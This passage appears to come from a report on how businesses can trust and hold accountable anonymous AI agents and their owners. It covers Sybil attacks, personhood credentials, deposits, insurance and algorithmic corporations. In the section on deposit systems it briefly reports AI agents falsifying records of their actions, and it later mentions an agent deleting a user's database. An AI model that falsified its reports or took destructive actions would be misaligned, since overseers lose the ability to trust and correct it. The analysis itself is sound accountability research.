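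The manufacturer should therefore ask each issuer what it has observed directly. A bank that copied a company's name from the register can still report that customers have paid the company every month for three years. This is good evidence that the company isn't a shell bought last week. Asking for a similar history would have raised doubts about "Vadim Sokolov", whose tax number was only days old when he applied for a visa. It would have been less useful for exposing the Russian officer who spent years as "Ivan Zhikharev". The mechanic who fronts for a swindler would pass, since he has a real bank account and job.

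The translator gains more from these issuers. Her host country can confirm that she has lived there and paid taxes for four years, and a foreign university can confirm her degree. Her home government can't order either to withdraw its statement. An exiles' association may know her better than any office does, but Zhikharev's success with the Russian opposition in Lithuania shows that a patient infiltrator can win the trust of such a group.

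### One actor posing as many

Rules that count issuers, referees or customers fail if one actor can pose as several. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers three identities to report good dealings with a fourth, so a supplier that looks up the fourth finds three satisfied partners that all have the same owner.

Moltbook, a social network for agents, shows how easy it can be to create extra identities. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). The security company Wiz, which found that anyone could read the site's database, counted about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site set no limit on how fast people could register agents, so a simple program could have added millions. Moltbook also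 had no way to check whether an "agent" was software or a human typing.

The 17,000 are accounts, so the number of people could be even lower if some people opened several. Running many agents becomes an attack when others mistake them for independent parties. A trader might legitimately run ten to compare prices.

The same trick works against a *k*-of-*n* rule. Anyone can start issuing credentials for decentralised identifiers, so if the manufacturer accepted vouchers from any two issuers, a swindler could create both. The manufacturer, or someone it trusts, therefore has to list the *n* issuers in advance.

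### Credentials for being one person

The usual defences against people with many accounts are weak. Websites ask for a telephone number or a payment card, but Reid and colleagues point out that getting either one often depends on an earlier identity check. Telephone numbers are also easy to get in bulk.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. It could work as follows:

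1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person and is new to it, using identity documents, body measurements or vouching.
2. The applicant's phone creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer adds the public key to a list.
3. To register an agent with a supplier, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the supplier that the phone holds a private key matching some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
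4. The phone also computes a number for that supplier, *N* = H(private key, supplier's name), where H is a hash, and proves that it did so correctly.

The supplier stores *N*, which cryptographers call a nullifier. If the same person comes back with a second agent, the phone produces the same *N*, so the supplier can apply one credit limit to both agents or bar a cheat without learning his name. The phone produces a different *N* for each supplier, so two suppliers can't match their records by comparing these numbers. In China's identity layer, a supplier that has banned an owner can't recognise that owner's next agent.

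With such a credential, a swindler's fifty agents would share a limit of two unpaid pumps. He could still pay other people to let him use their credentials, and Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can open many accounts. A swindler who gets a replacement credential with a new key also gets a new *N*, so issuers have to control replacements. The manufacturer still can't sue the swindler because it doesn't know his name.

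Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single worldwide issuer would have too much power over people's lives. But each issuer can give the same person one credential, so if the manufacturer accepts any of three issuers, one person can open three accounts and owe for six pumps. If each account instead requires credentials from *k* of *n* issuers, and nobody may use a credential twice, one person can open at most *n*/*k* accounts, rounded down. Requiring two of three issuers therefore limits each person to one account, but it excludes people who can get only one credential.

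Preventing duplicate credentials can conflict with keeping issuers independent. Two issuers that rely on the same state identity card could check with each other whether someone has already used it, which would stop most people from getting a credential from both. But errors in the card would affect both issuers. Issuers that use unrelated methods avoid these shared errors but can't easily tell when they have enrolled the same person.

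### Iris scans and World ID

World ID is the largest attempt to establish personhood without state papers. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, built the Orb, which photographs a person's irises. Users later confirm who they are with a phone camera and an app that compares them with the encrypted record from the Orb (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*). World says it can't read these records.

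More than 18 million people had enrolled in World by July 2026, and apps had used over 475 million of their proofs, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*. That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide. In October, World announced that Zoom and several financial firms were adopting its system. The software companies Okta and Vercel have been working with World on tools to show that a human approved an AI system's action, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

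A corrupt passport office can't create a World ID for a fictitious person, because an iris scanner called an Orb has to scan someone who hasn't already enrolled. A person whose government refuses her a passport can still enrol. But a relying party then has to trust the Orb and the organisation behind it. Adler and colleagues warn that outsiders can hardly rule out hidden weaknesses in specialised scanning hardware, even if its maker publishes the design. Someone who could make an Orb accept artificial irises could create any number of World IDs for people who don't exist.

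States can also stop World's iris scanning. Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025, and in October the Philippines ordered it to stop collecting data, according to heise online's *Data protection violation*. Colombia ordered it to shut down the same month. World told the Colombian regulator that its findings relied on outdated policies and technology and that the company stores no biometric data, as Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut down citing biometrics compliance failures* reports. Thailand's regulator objected to collecting iris scans in exchange for cryptocurrency and ordered World to delete 1.2 million scans, according to The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*, which also lists earlier bans in Brazil and Kenya. Courts or regulators have overturned some earlier bans, so the list may change again.

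The regulators reasonably worried about consent, since a poor person may find it hard to refuse payment for a scan. The payments also matter to suppliers, because someone who enrolled only for the money may be willing to sell use of the credential.

A supplier also needs to know which check a World ID is based on. Each company that uses the system chooses the level of verification it requires. In October 2024, World began testing credentials based on passports and similar documents in some countries, according to Biometric Update's *We need more orbs lots more orbs*. A credential based only on a passport is no more reliable than the office that issued the passport.

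### Private proofs from a passport chip

A phone can read a passport's chip and prove that the data carry a valid state signature without revealing the holder's name. The proof can also include a number like *N*, so that a supplier can limit each passport to one account. World published free software for private proofs of this general kind in September 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*).

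This method is attractive because so many people already have chip passports, but any fault in how a country issues passports carries over to the proofs. A hostile state could sign 10,000 passports for people who don't exist, and each would produce a valid proof and a different number. The supplier would be less likely to notice than with ordinary passports, because it couldn't see odd names or consecutive passport numbers. At a minimum, the proof should show that the issuing country is on the supplier's own list. The method may also count people with two nationalities twice, and it leaves out people whose government refuses them a passport.

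The simplest version wouldn't protect the translator from her government either. If *N* depends only on the supplier's name and the data on the chip, the state that wrote those data can compute *N* for every citizen. It can then find her if it has the supplier's records. Adler and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which a separate issuer records that someone has used a certain identity document, but not which credential they obtained with it. *N* then depends on a private key stored only on her phone.

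### Vouching by people already verified

A third way to establish personhood is a vouching network, or "web of trust", in which a small group of verified people vouches for others, who can later vouch in turn. People who join through vouching need neither an official ID nor a biometric scan. The first members may be verified by official IDs or biometric checks, in which case a bad state issuer can corrupt the network from the start. They may instead be verified at "pseudonym parties", gatherings held at the same time in different places so that nobody can attend two.

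Adler and colleagues find that vouching is good evidence that a person exists but weak evidence that he has joined only once. A trader could join once through his relatives in one town and again through his customers in another, and neither group would know about the other.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, and each member may vouch for five people. Three dishonest members can admit five invented people. Those five have 25 vouches, enough to admit eight more, who can admit another 13. After three rounds the three members control 26 false identities, and the rule allows them to continue.

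Tightening the limit helps only by stopping the network's own growth. If each member may vouch for *m* people and each newcomer needs *v* vouchers, *c* colluders can create at most

*mc* / (*v* − *m*)

false members when *m* is smaller than *v*. With *m* = 2, *v* = 3 and *c* = 3, that is no more than six. But the same formula limits how many honest people the founders can bring in. Any rule that lets an honest network keep growing by vouching alone lets a dishonest group within it grow too. The network therefore needs something else, such as a long wait before new members may vouch, expulsion for those who vouch for a false person, or a biometric check for duplicates.

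Evidence from agent registries is discouraging. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines feedback on agents registered under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard. Its tests flagged 96.3% of the feedback on BSC, the most contaminated blockchain it covers, as coming from Sybil identities. These were ratings of agents rather than people vouching for people, so the figure is weak evidence about a network whose members have met. It does suggest that fake identities can supply most of the feedback when praise is valuable and new identities cost almost nothing.

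References written by people have failed on a smaller scale. Penalising the activists who wrote references for Zhikharev might have made others more careful, but it would also have made them slower to vouch for genuine refugees.

### Thresholds in agent software

Most designs for agent credentials leave the choice of issuers to someone else. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls its system "trustless", but its security analysis assumes that the issuer does its job correctly. The method can detect a stolen or replayed credential, but not a false one signed by a corrupt issuer.

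NANDA, a proposed worldwide index of agents led from MIT, gives relying parties more control. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes how each agent would have a signed description listing its abilities, addresses and credentials from outside issuers. The manufacturer's software could accept only issuers on its own list, consult a reputation score for each issuer, or demand a threshold, such as "at least two independent audits". Audits of an agent's abilities don't identify its principal, but the software could apply a similar threshold to identity credentials.

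Software can count signatures but can't detect whether the signers are independent. NANDA makes this harder by letting groups of issuers recognise each other through cross-signing. If issuer B endorses whatever issuer A has approved, A's mistaken approval may look like two independent ones. The false praise that spread through the ERC-8004 registries could distort reputation scores.

The manufacturer could reduce the problem by requiring each credential to state which records the issuer consulted and what it observed directly. Suppose a trader's agent presents a register entry, a company identifier, a bank's confirmation of the company's name, and a foreign supplier's record of three years of paid invoices. The identifier and the bank's confirmation both rely on the register, so the software should count the four credentials as two sources. An issuer might lie about what it consulted, but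 the manufacturer could then remove that issuer from the list for a reason anyone can check.

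## Accountability when no name can be trusted

Combining evidence helps only if some of it is sound. The manufacturer may meet a trader whose register is corrupt, whose bank copied his details from that register, and whom no other supplier knows. The manufacturer then has no name it can rely on. Whether it can still sell him pumps depends on why it needed a name.

A verified name can help deter cheats, compensate victims, keep out repeat offenders and punish the guilty. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for liability law, draws a related distinction between insurance, which settles who pays, and liability law, which settles who is responsible and why.

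| Purpose | What it requires | Without a name |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The cheat expects to lose more than he gains | Possible if he has money or future business at stake |
| Compensation | Money that the victim can reach | Possible up to the amount that someone has set aside or guaranteed |
| Exclusion | A way to recognise the cheat, or a high cost of starting again | Partly possible, with a personhood credential or an entry fee |
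| Punishment | A person within reach of a court | Impossible, apart from keeping any money he left |

### Does a legal remedy need a name?

He and colleagues compare four ways to hold an agent accountable: observing it, keeping a public record of its conduct, preventing harmful actions, and tracing an action to a legal person. They consider all four useful, but argue that only tracing supports a legal remedy for fraud, injury or breach of contract. In steps, the argument is:

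1. Someone who watches an anonymous agent cheat still has nobody to sue.
2. A damaged reputation does not repay the victim.
3. No preventive system stops every harm.
4. A reliable and lawful path to a definite legal person gives the victim a defendant.
5. Only such a path therefore carries legal force.

The points about observation and reputation are right. Prevention does leave some harm, but the need for a remedy depends on how much. If the manufacturer ships its pumps only after the payment is final, a cheat can waste its time but can't take the pumps, so the manufacturer has little need of a remedy.

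A victim who knows which principal is responsible for an agent may still be unable to get compensation. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that the principal may be dead, insolvent, hard to find or outside the court's jurisdiction. Suppose the manufacturer knows exactly who owes it $20,000, but courts in the debtor's country enforce one foreign claim in ten, and a lawsuit costs $3,000. The manufacturer can expect to recover only $2,000, less than the cost of the lawsuit, so it won't sue.

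The conclusion also overlooks property that a victim can reach without finding its owner. Maritime law lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner never appears. A deposit can work similarly, but somebody trustworthy has to hold the money and judge the claims. The manufacturer therefore still needs a reliable identity, but it can be that of a bank, insurer or marketplace in a country with working courts instead of the trader's. Still, He and colleagues are right about punishment, and about losses larger than the deposit.

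### Deposits that a cheat forfeits

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a working deposit system for companies that provide agents. In their example, an email assistant's provider promises that it will write only to people on a list. The provider sets aside 1 ether, a digital currency, and offers 0.1 ether for a proven breach. The system works as follows:

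1. The provider writes the promise as a rule that a computer can check, and locks the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed conditions.
2. While the agent works, software records each action it takes through its tools and each approval it receives.
3. After every record, the software hashes all the records so far, signs the hash and sends it to the user.
4. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and puts down a bond.
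5. The provider has three days to give the records to an independent verifier. If they are missing or don't match the hash, the user wins.
6. Otherwise the verifier applies the rule. If it finds a breach, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. If not, the provider keeps the bond.

The signed hashes are necessary because agents sometimes falsify records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of an attack by AI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. The investigators found that agents had altered the reported results of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

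In tests on three sets of tasks, the system detected a breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when agents recorded approvals and sensitive actions in a structured form instead of ordinary prose. The false-positive rate was about 7% in both cases.

These detection rates affect how large a deposit must be. If a cheat gains *G* and has a chance *p* of forfeiting a deposit *S*, he expects to end up with *G* − *pS*. Cheating stops paying when

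*S* > *G* / *p*

For $20,000 worth of pumps, the deposit would have to exceed these amounts:

| Chance that the cheat forfeits it | Deposit |
|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 |
| 79.8% | $25,100 |
| 63.6% | $31,400 |
| 25% | $80,000 |

An unpaid invoice is easy to prove from bank records, so the manufacturer would be near the top of the table. A supplier worried that an agent will secretly pass on its designs would be near the bottom, because it may never learn of the breach. Even the measured rates apply only when someone files a claim.

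Large payouts also attract false claims. If 6.7% of claims against honest traders succeeded, a false claim for $31,400 would win about $2,100 on average. The bond would have to be about $2,260 to make such claims unprofitable, and a genuine victim may not be able to afford that.

Hua and colleagues' system assumes that the provider installs the recording software honestly. That is reasonable for an established company but not for an unidentified trader, who could alter the software to record whatever he likes. The manufacturer would therefore want its evidence from a bank or carrier. It would also want a deposit reserved for its own order. In the email example, one reserve covers all users, so if the agent wronged a hundred of them at once, the reserve would pay ten and the other ninety would have to wait until someone added money.

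### Who can't afford a deposit

The trader asked for thirty days' credit because he won't have $20,000 until he has sold the pumps. If he had $20,000 for a deposit, he could pay in advance. A deposit large enough to protect the manufacturer therefore removes most of the benefit of credit.

It also costs poor traders more than rich ones. Someone who borrows at 24% a year pays $400 to lock up $20,000 for a month, while someone who borrows at 6% pays $100. A trader who can't borrow at all is shut out, however honest he is.

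*The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that agents without assets can't offer collateral, and suggests that they stake their reputations instead. This may deter some cheats, but it doesn't compensate their victims. A manufacturer cheated by a trader, for example, would still lack the money it needs to pay its workers.

Escrow, which holds a payment until the work is done, is more useful for services. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes it for agents' fees. If a job requires an agent to handle a customer's money, the agent's provider must also post collateral before receiving the money, and the customer can buy additional cover. A designer without savings could work under the basic arrangement, since the customer puts up the fee. The pump trader gains less from escrow because he has to pay.

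### Reputation tied to a key

A trader who always signs with the same key can build a record without giving his name. The record deters him from cheating if the future business he would lose is worth more than what he would gain by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines when this condition holds.

Suppose the trader's record brings him $1,500 of profit a month, and a new key would bring nothing for the first six months. Abandoning the old key then costs him $9,000. He has no reason to run off with ten pumps worth $5,000, but he gains $11,000 if he takes forty worth $20,000.

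A better reputation does not necessarily make the trader safer to deal with. If his business doubles, abandoning the key costs him $18,000, but he may also be able to get eighty pumps on credit. Cheating would then gain him $22,000. Gatta and colleagues show that the temptation to cheat can grow with reputation whenever the amount a trader can take grows faster than the value of his future business. The manufacturer should therefore compare the credit it offers with what the relationship is worth to the trader, instead of raising the limit automatically after each payment.

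A stake can make up the difference. In their model, an agent handles an amount *V* of other people's money. It could steal a share *θ*, or earn a share *f* in fees by being honest. Starting again after a theft costs *R*, and locking up each dollar of stake costs *a*. Leaving aside future business and the cost of doing good work, the stake must be at least this share of *V*:

(*θ* − *f* − *R*/*V*) / (1 − *a*)

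Take an agent that handles $100,000, could steal 80% of it and earns a 5% fee. If starting again costs $5,000 and each dollar of stake costs two cents, the required share is

(0.80 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 0.98 ≈ 71%

Locking up $71,400 then costs the honest agent about $1,430, more than a quarter of its $5,000 fee. Future business would reduce the stake it needs. In the model, a thief always forfeits the stake, so the required stake would be larger if thieves were less likely to be caught.

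Deterrence also depends on what happens after a theft. If customers keep accepting a thief's old key with a somewhat lower rating, he keeps part of his reputation. Gatta and colleagues find that, other things being equal, forcing him to start from nothing deters theft more. This works only while a new identity is slow to build up, and a thief with many keys can shorten the wait by using them to rate one another highly.

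### Insurance and guarantees

The manufacturer could insure its invoices. The insurer wouldn't have to identify each trader if it knew how often such traders failed to pay. In the earlier example, about 8% of the traders who had paid for three small orders were swindlers. If each of these swindlers then took forty pumps without paying, costing the manufacturer $16,000 each time, the insurer would need to charge at least 8% × $16,000 = $1,280 per order, almost a third of the manufacturer's profit on a paid order.

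Insurance compensates the manufacturer but doesn't deter the swindlers, who pay none of the premium. It may also make the manufacturer less careful about whom it supplies. *Acting with AI* warns that this problem, known as moral hazard, can arise unless liability is tied to checks on the agent.

A performance bond, common in construction, is closer to what the manufacturer needs than the trader's own liability insurance, which usually excludes deliberate fraud. The bond's issuer pays the customer if the builder fails to do the work, then tries to recover the money from the builder. Here the issuer would have to know the trader or take security from him, but the manufacturer would only have to know the issuer.

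Insurers still have little experience with agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that most of the risk from agents is in existing cyber and liability policies that don't price it separately. In one survey, almost half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risks adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had mature governance for autonomous agents. The report argues that insurers could offer a single company billions of dollars of cover by 2030, but only if they work together.

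### An intermediary that answers for the agent

A marketplace, payment network or hosting company could guarantee the agents it admits. Cash machines already work on this principle. Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, a practitioner's submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives the example of a customer who withdraws $200 from another bank's machine on a Saturday. The two banks settle on Monday using the transaction record. The bank that owns the machine doesn't have to pursue the customer, because it has a claim on a bank it knows.

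An intermediary can also spread losses across many traders when each is too poor to put up a deposit covering its own default. Suppose a marketplace guarantees $1,000 of credit for each of 1,000 traders, and 5% of them default on the full amount. It loses $50,000, which it can cover by charging each trader a $50 fee. An honest trader then pays $50 instead of having to find a $1,000 deposit. If 40% defaulted, the fee would be $400 and many honest traders would leave, so the marketplace has a strong reason to identify swindlers.

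Few intermediaries will volunteer to accept liability for an agent's actions. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 capped the companies' liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. For a customer paying $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400. These terms also apply only between the AI company and its customer, so they give no rights to a supplier cheated by the customer's agent. After Replit's coding agent deleted a user's database, the company's chief executive promised a refund, but only as a matter of goodwill.

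Arbel and colleagues suggest making businesses jointly liable for harm if they fail to verify the agents they deal with. This would encourage checks, but it could also lead businesses to refuse agents from whole countries, much as banks closed the accounts of the Somali money-transfer firms because that was cheaper than judging their risk. A fixed limit on liability for each agent would let businesses price the potential loss, which would give them less reason to refuse.

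### Narrow permissions and reversible orders

An intermediary can reduce what it might have to pay by limiting what its agents can do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent have a testable statement of how independently it works, where it works, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. Agents in the most autonomous category need no human approval when they act, but software must block anything outside their limits. A platform could make a similar statement about all the agents it hosts, for example that none can order more than $1,000 of goods on credit. If one agent bypassed the limit, the statement would become void for every agent that relied on the platform's controls.

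Somebody still has to verify the controls, because a swindler who runs an agent on his own server can claim any limit he likes. The manufacturer is safest enforcing limits in its own ordering system, which can refuse credit no matter what the agent requests.

Reversibility helps if a mistake comes to light in time. Erik P observes that methods for undoing an action are mature for financial transactions, rare for email and nonexistent for physical actions. But a reversible payment protects the buyer at the seller's expense. If the trader could take the pumps and then cancel his payment, the manufacturer would be no better off than if it had sold them on credit, so it should wait until the payment is final before releasing them.

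Exporters have an older way to deal with strangers. They send the shipping documents to a bank at the destination, which releases them only when the buyer pays, and the buyer needs the documents to collect the goods. If the buyer never pays, the exporter loses the cost of transport and has to find another buyer, but still owns the goods. The exporter must trust the bank and the carrier, but doesn't need to know who the buyer is.

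### A company run by AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it, and its human owners would have to disclose their identities. An AI manager would hold the A-corp's private key and issue limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public registry would list the keys and could also list their limits, so a supplier could check an order in well under a second.

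Anything an agent did with a valid key would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp couldn't escape a contract by blaming a sub-agent. A victim could sue the A-corp and take its assets. The owners would normally lose only what they had invested, but a court could hold them personally liable if they had left the A-corp with too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud.

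The proposal is also meant to deter the AI systems themselves. Whatever their goals, they need money and computing power to pursue them, so they would avoid acts that cost the A-corp its assets. Those that managed their A-corps badly would run out of resources. The argument applies whether or not AI is conscious, but only to agents with goals that outlast the current task. An agent whose only job is to place one fraudulent order has no later use for the assets, so the risk of losing them wouldn't deter it.

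Relying on the registry for names mostly shifts the problem to another issuer, where a corrupt official could register an owner who doesn't exist or one who is only a front. Arbel and colleagues suggest that American states could extend their existing company registers, but most of these don't record who ultimately owns a company. They would also let countries recognise each other's A-corps if these met minimum standards, so somebody would again have to judge foreign registers.

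An A-corp could be a better source of compensation, because a court can seize its assets without knowing who owns it. But Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to hold differing amounts of capital, and a new one may have almost none. The manufacturer would need a reliable bank to confirm that the A-corp has $20,000 that its owner can't withdraw before the invoice is settled. The manufacturer would then be relying on a deposit, which has the same disadvantage for a trader who has no cash.

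Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because some agents will lie about their status and some businesses will prefer not to ask. So they want the law to eventually require agents to carry A-corp credentials and businesses to check them. If the refugee translator could register only with her home government, this rule would remove the alternatives that let her work without that government's approval.

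### Two choices in an open environment

Reid and colleagues set out two options for organisations whose agents operate on the open internet. An organisation can tightly restrict what its agent may do, or it can use a general-purpose agent and take part in "polycentric governance", in which several bodies make rules and none is in overall charge.

The manufacturer can choose the first option by itself. Its sales agent could be allowed to give quotations and accept prepaid orders, but not to grant credit. This is cheap and works against swindlers anywhere, but it loses honest customers who can't pay in advance.

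The second option requires suppliers, banks and marketplaces to agree on standards, such as how to prove non-payment, who may hold deposits and how to report a key used to cheat. A small manufacturer can't create these standards alone, and a swindler can avoid them by dealing with suppliers that haven't adopted them. It makes sense to start with a restricted agent and let it do more as trustworthy deposit holders and guarantors become available.

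### Selling forty pumps to a stranger

The unidentified trader could then buy in several ways, which differ in how much cash he needs and whom the manufacturer must trust.

| Arrangement | Manufacturer's main risk | What the trader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Almost none | $20,000 at once |
| Bank releases the documents on payment | Wasted transport | $20,000 when the pumps arrive |
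| Full deposit, then credit | The deposit holder fails or misjudges the claim | $20,000 that he can lock up |
| Marketplace guarantee | The marketplace can't or won't pay | A fee and the marketplace's acceptance |
| Credit based on a key's record | A $16,000 loss | A record worth more to him than the pumps |

If he can raise only $5,000, he could buy ten pumps at a time and pay the bank when they arrive. After four rounds he would have all forty. He would pay more for transport than a trader with a trusted name and might miss part of the season, but the manufacturer could serve him without risking $16,000.

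### Harms too large for any deposit

These arrangements work for pumps because the possible loss is known and money can cover it. Deposits are harder to rely on when an agent controls a water plant. Suppose a criminal hopes to extort $5 million by shutting the plant down, and has a one-in-ten chance of forfeiting his deposit. Only a deposit above $50 million would deter him, and the damage might exceed even that. No honest maintenance firm could lock up that much for each of its agents, and money could not make up for a death.

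Many victims also have no chance to ask for a deposit. Arbel and colleagues give the examples of a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle and a person shown in a faked video. The law could require insurance for such risks or create a fund to pay the victims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) lists proposals for shared insurance pools and public backstops. A fund can pay victims even if no one finds the culprit, but then taxpayers or honest operators bear the cost and the culprit goes unpunished.

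Deposits don't deter people who want something other than money, either. A hostile state would gladly forfeit a $1 million deposit if its agent could steal weapon designs.

Whoever controls access has to act before harms like these occur. The water plant should give an agent control only if a known party has accepted responsibility for it and a court can and will hold that party to account. This would exclude capable engineers from countries without a reliable issuer, unless an established employer or equipment supplier accepted responsibility for their agents.
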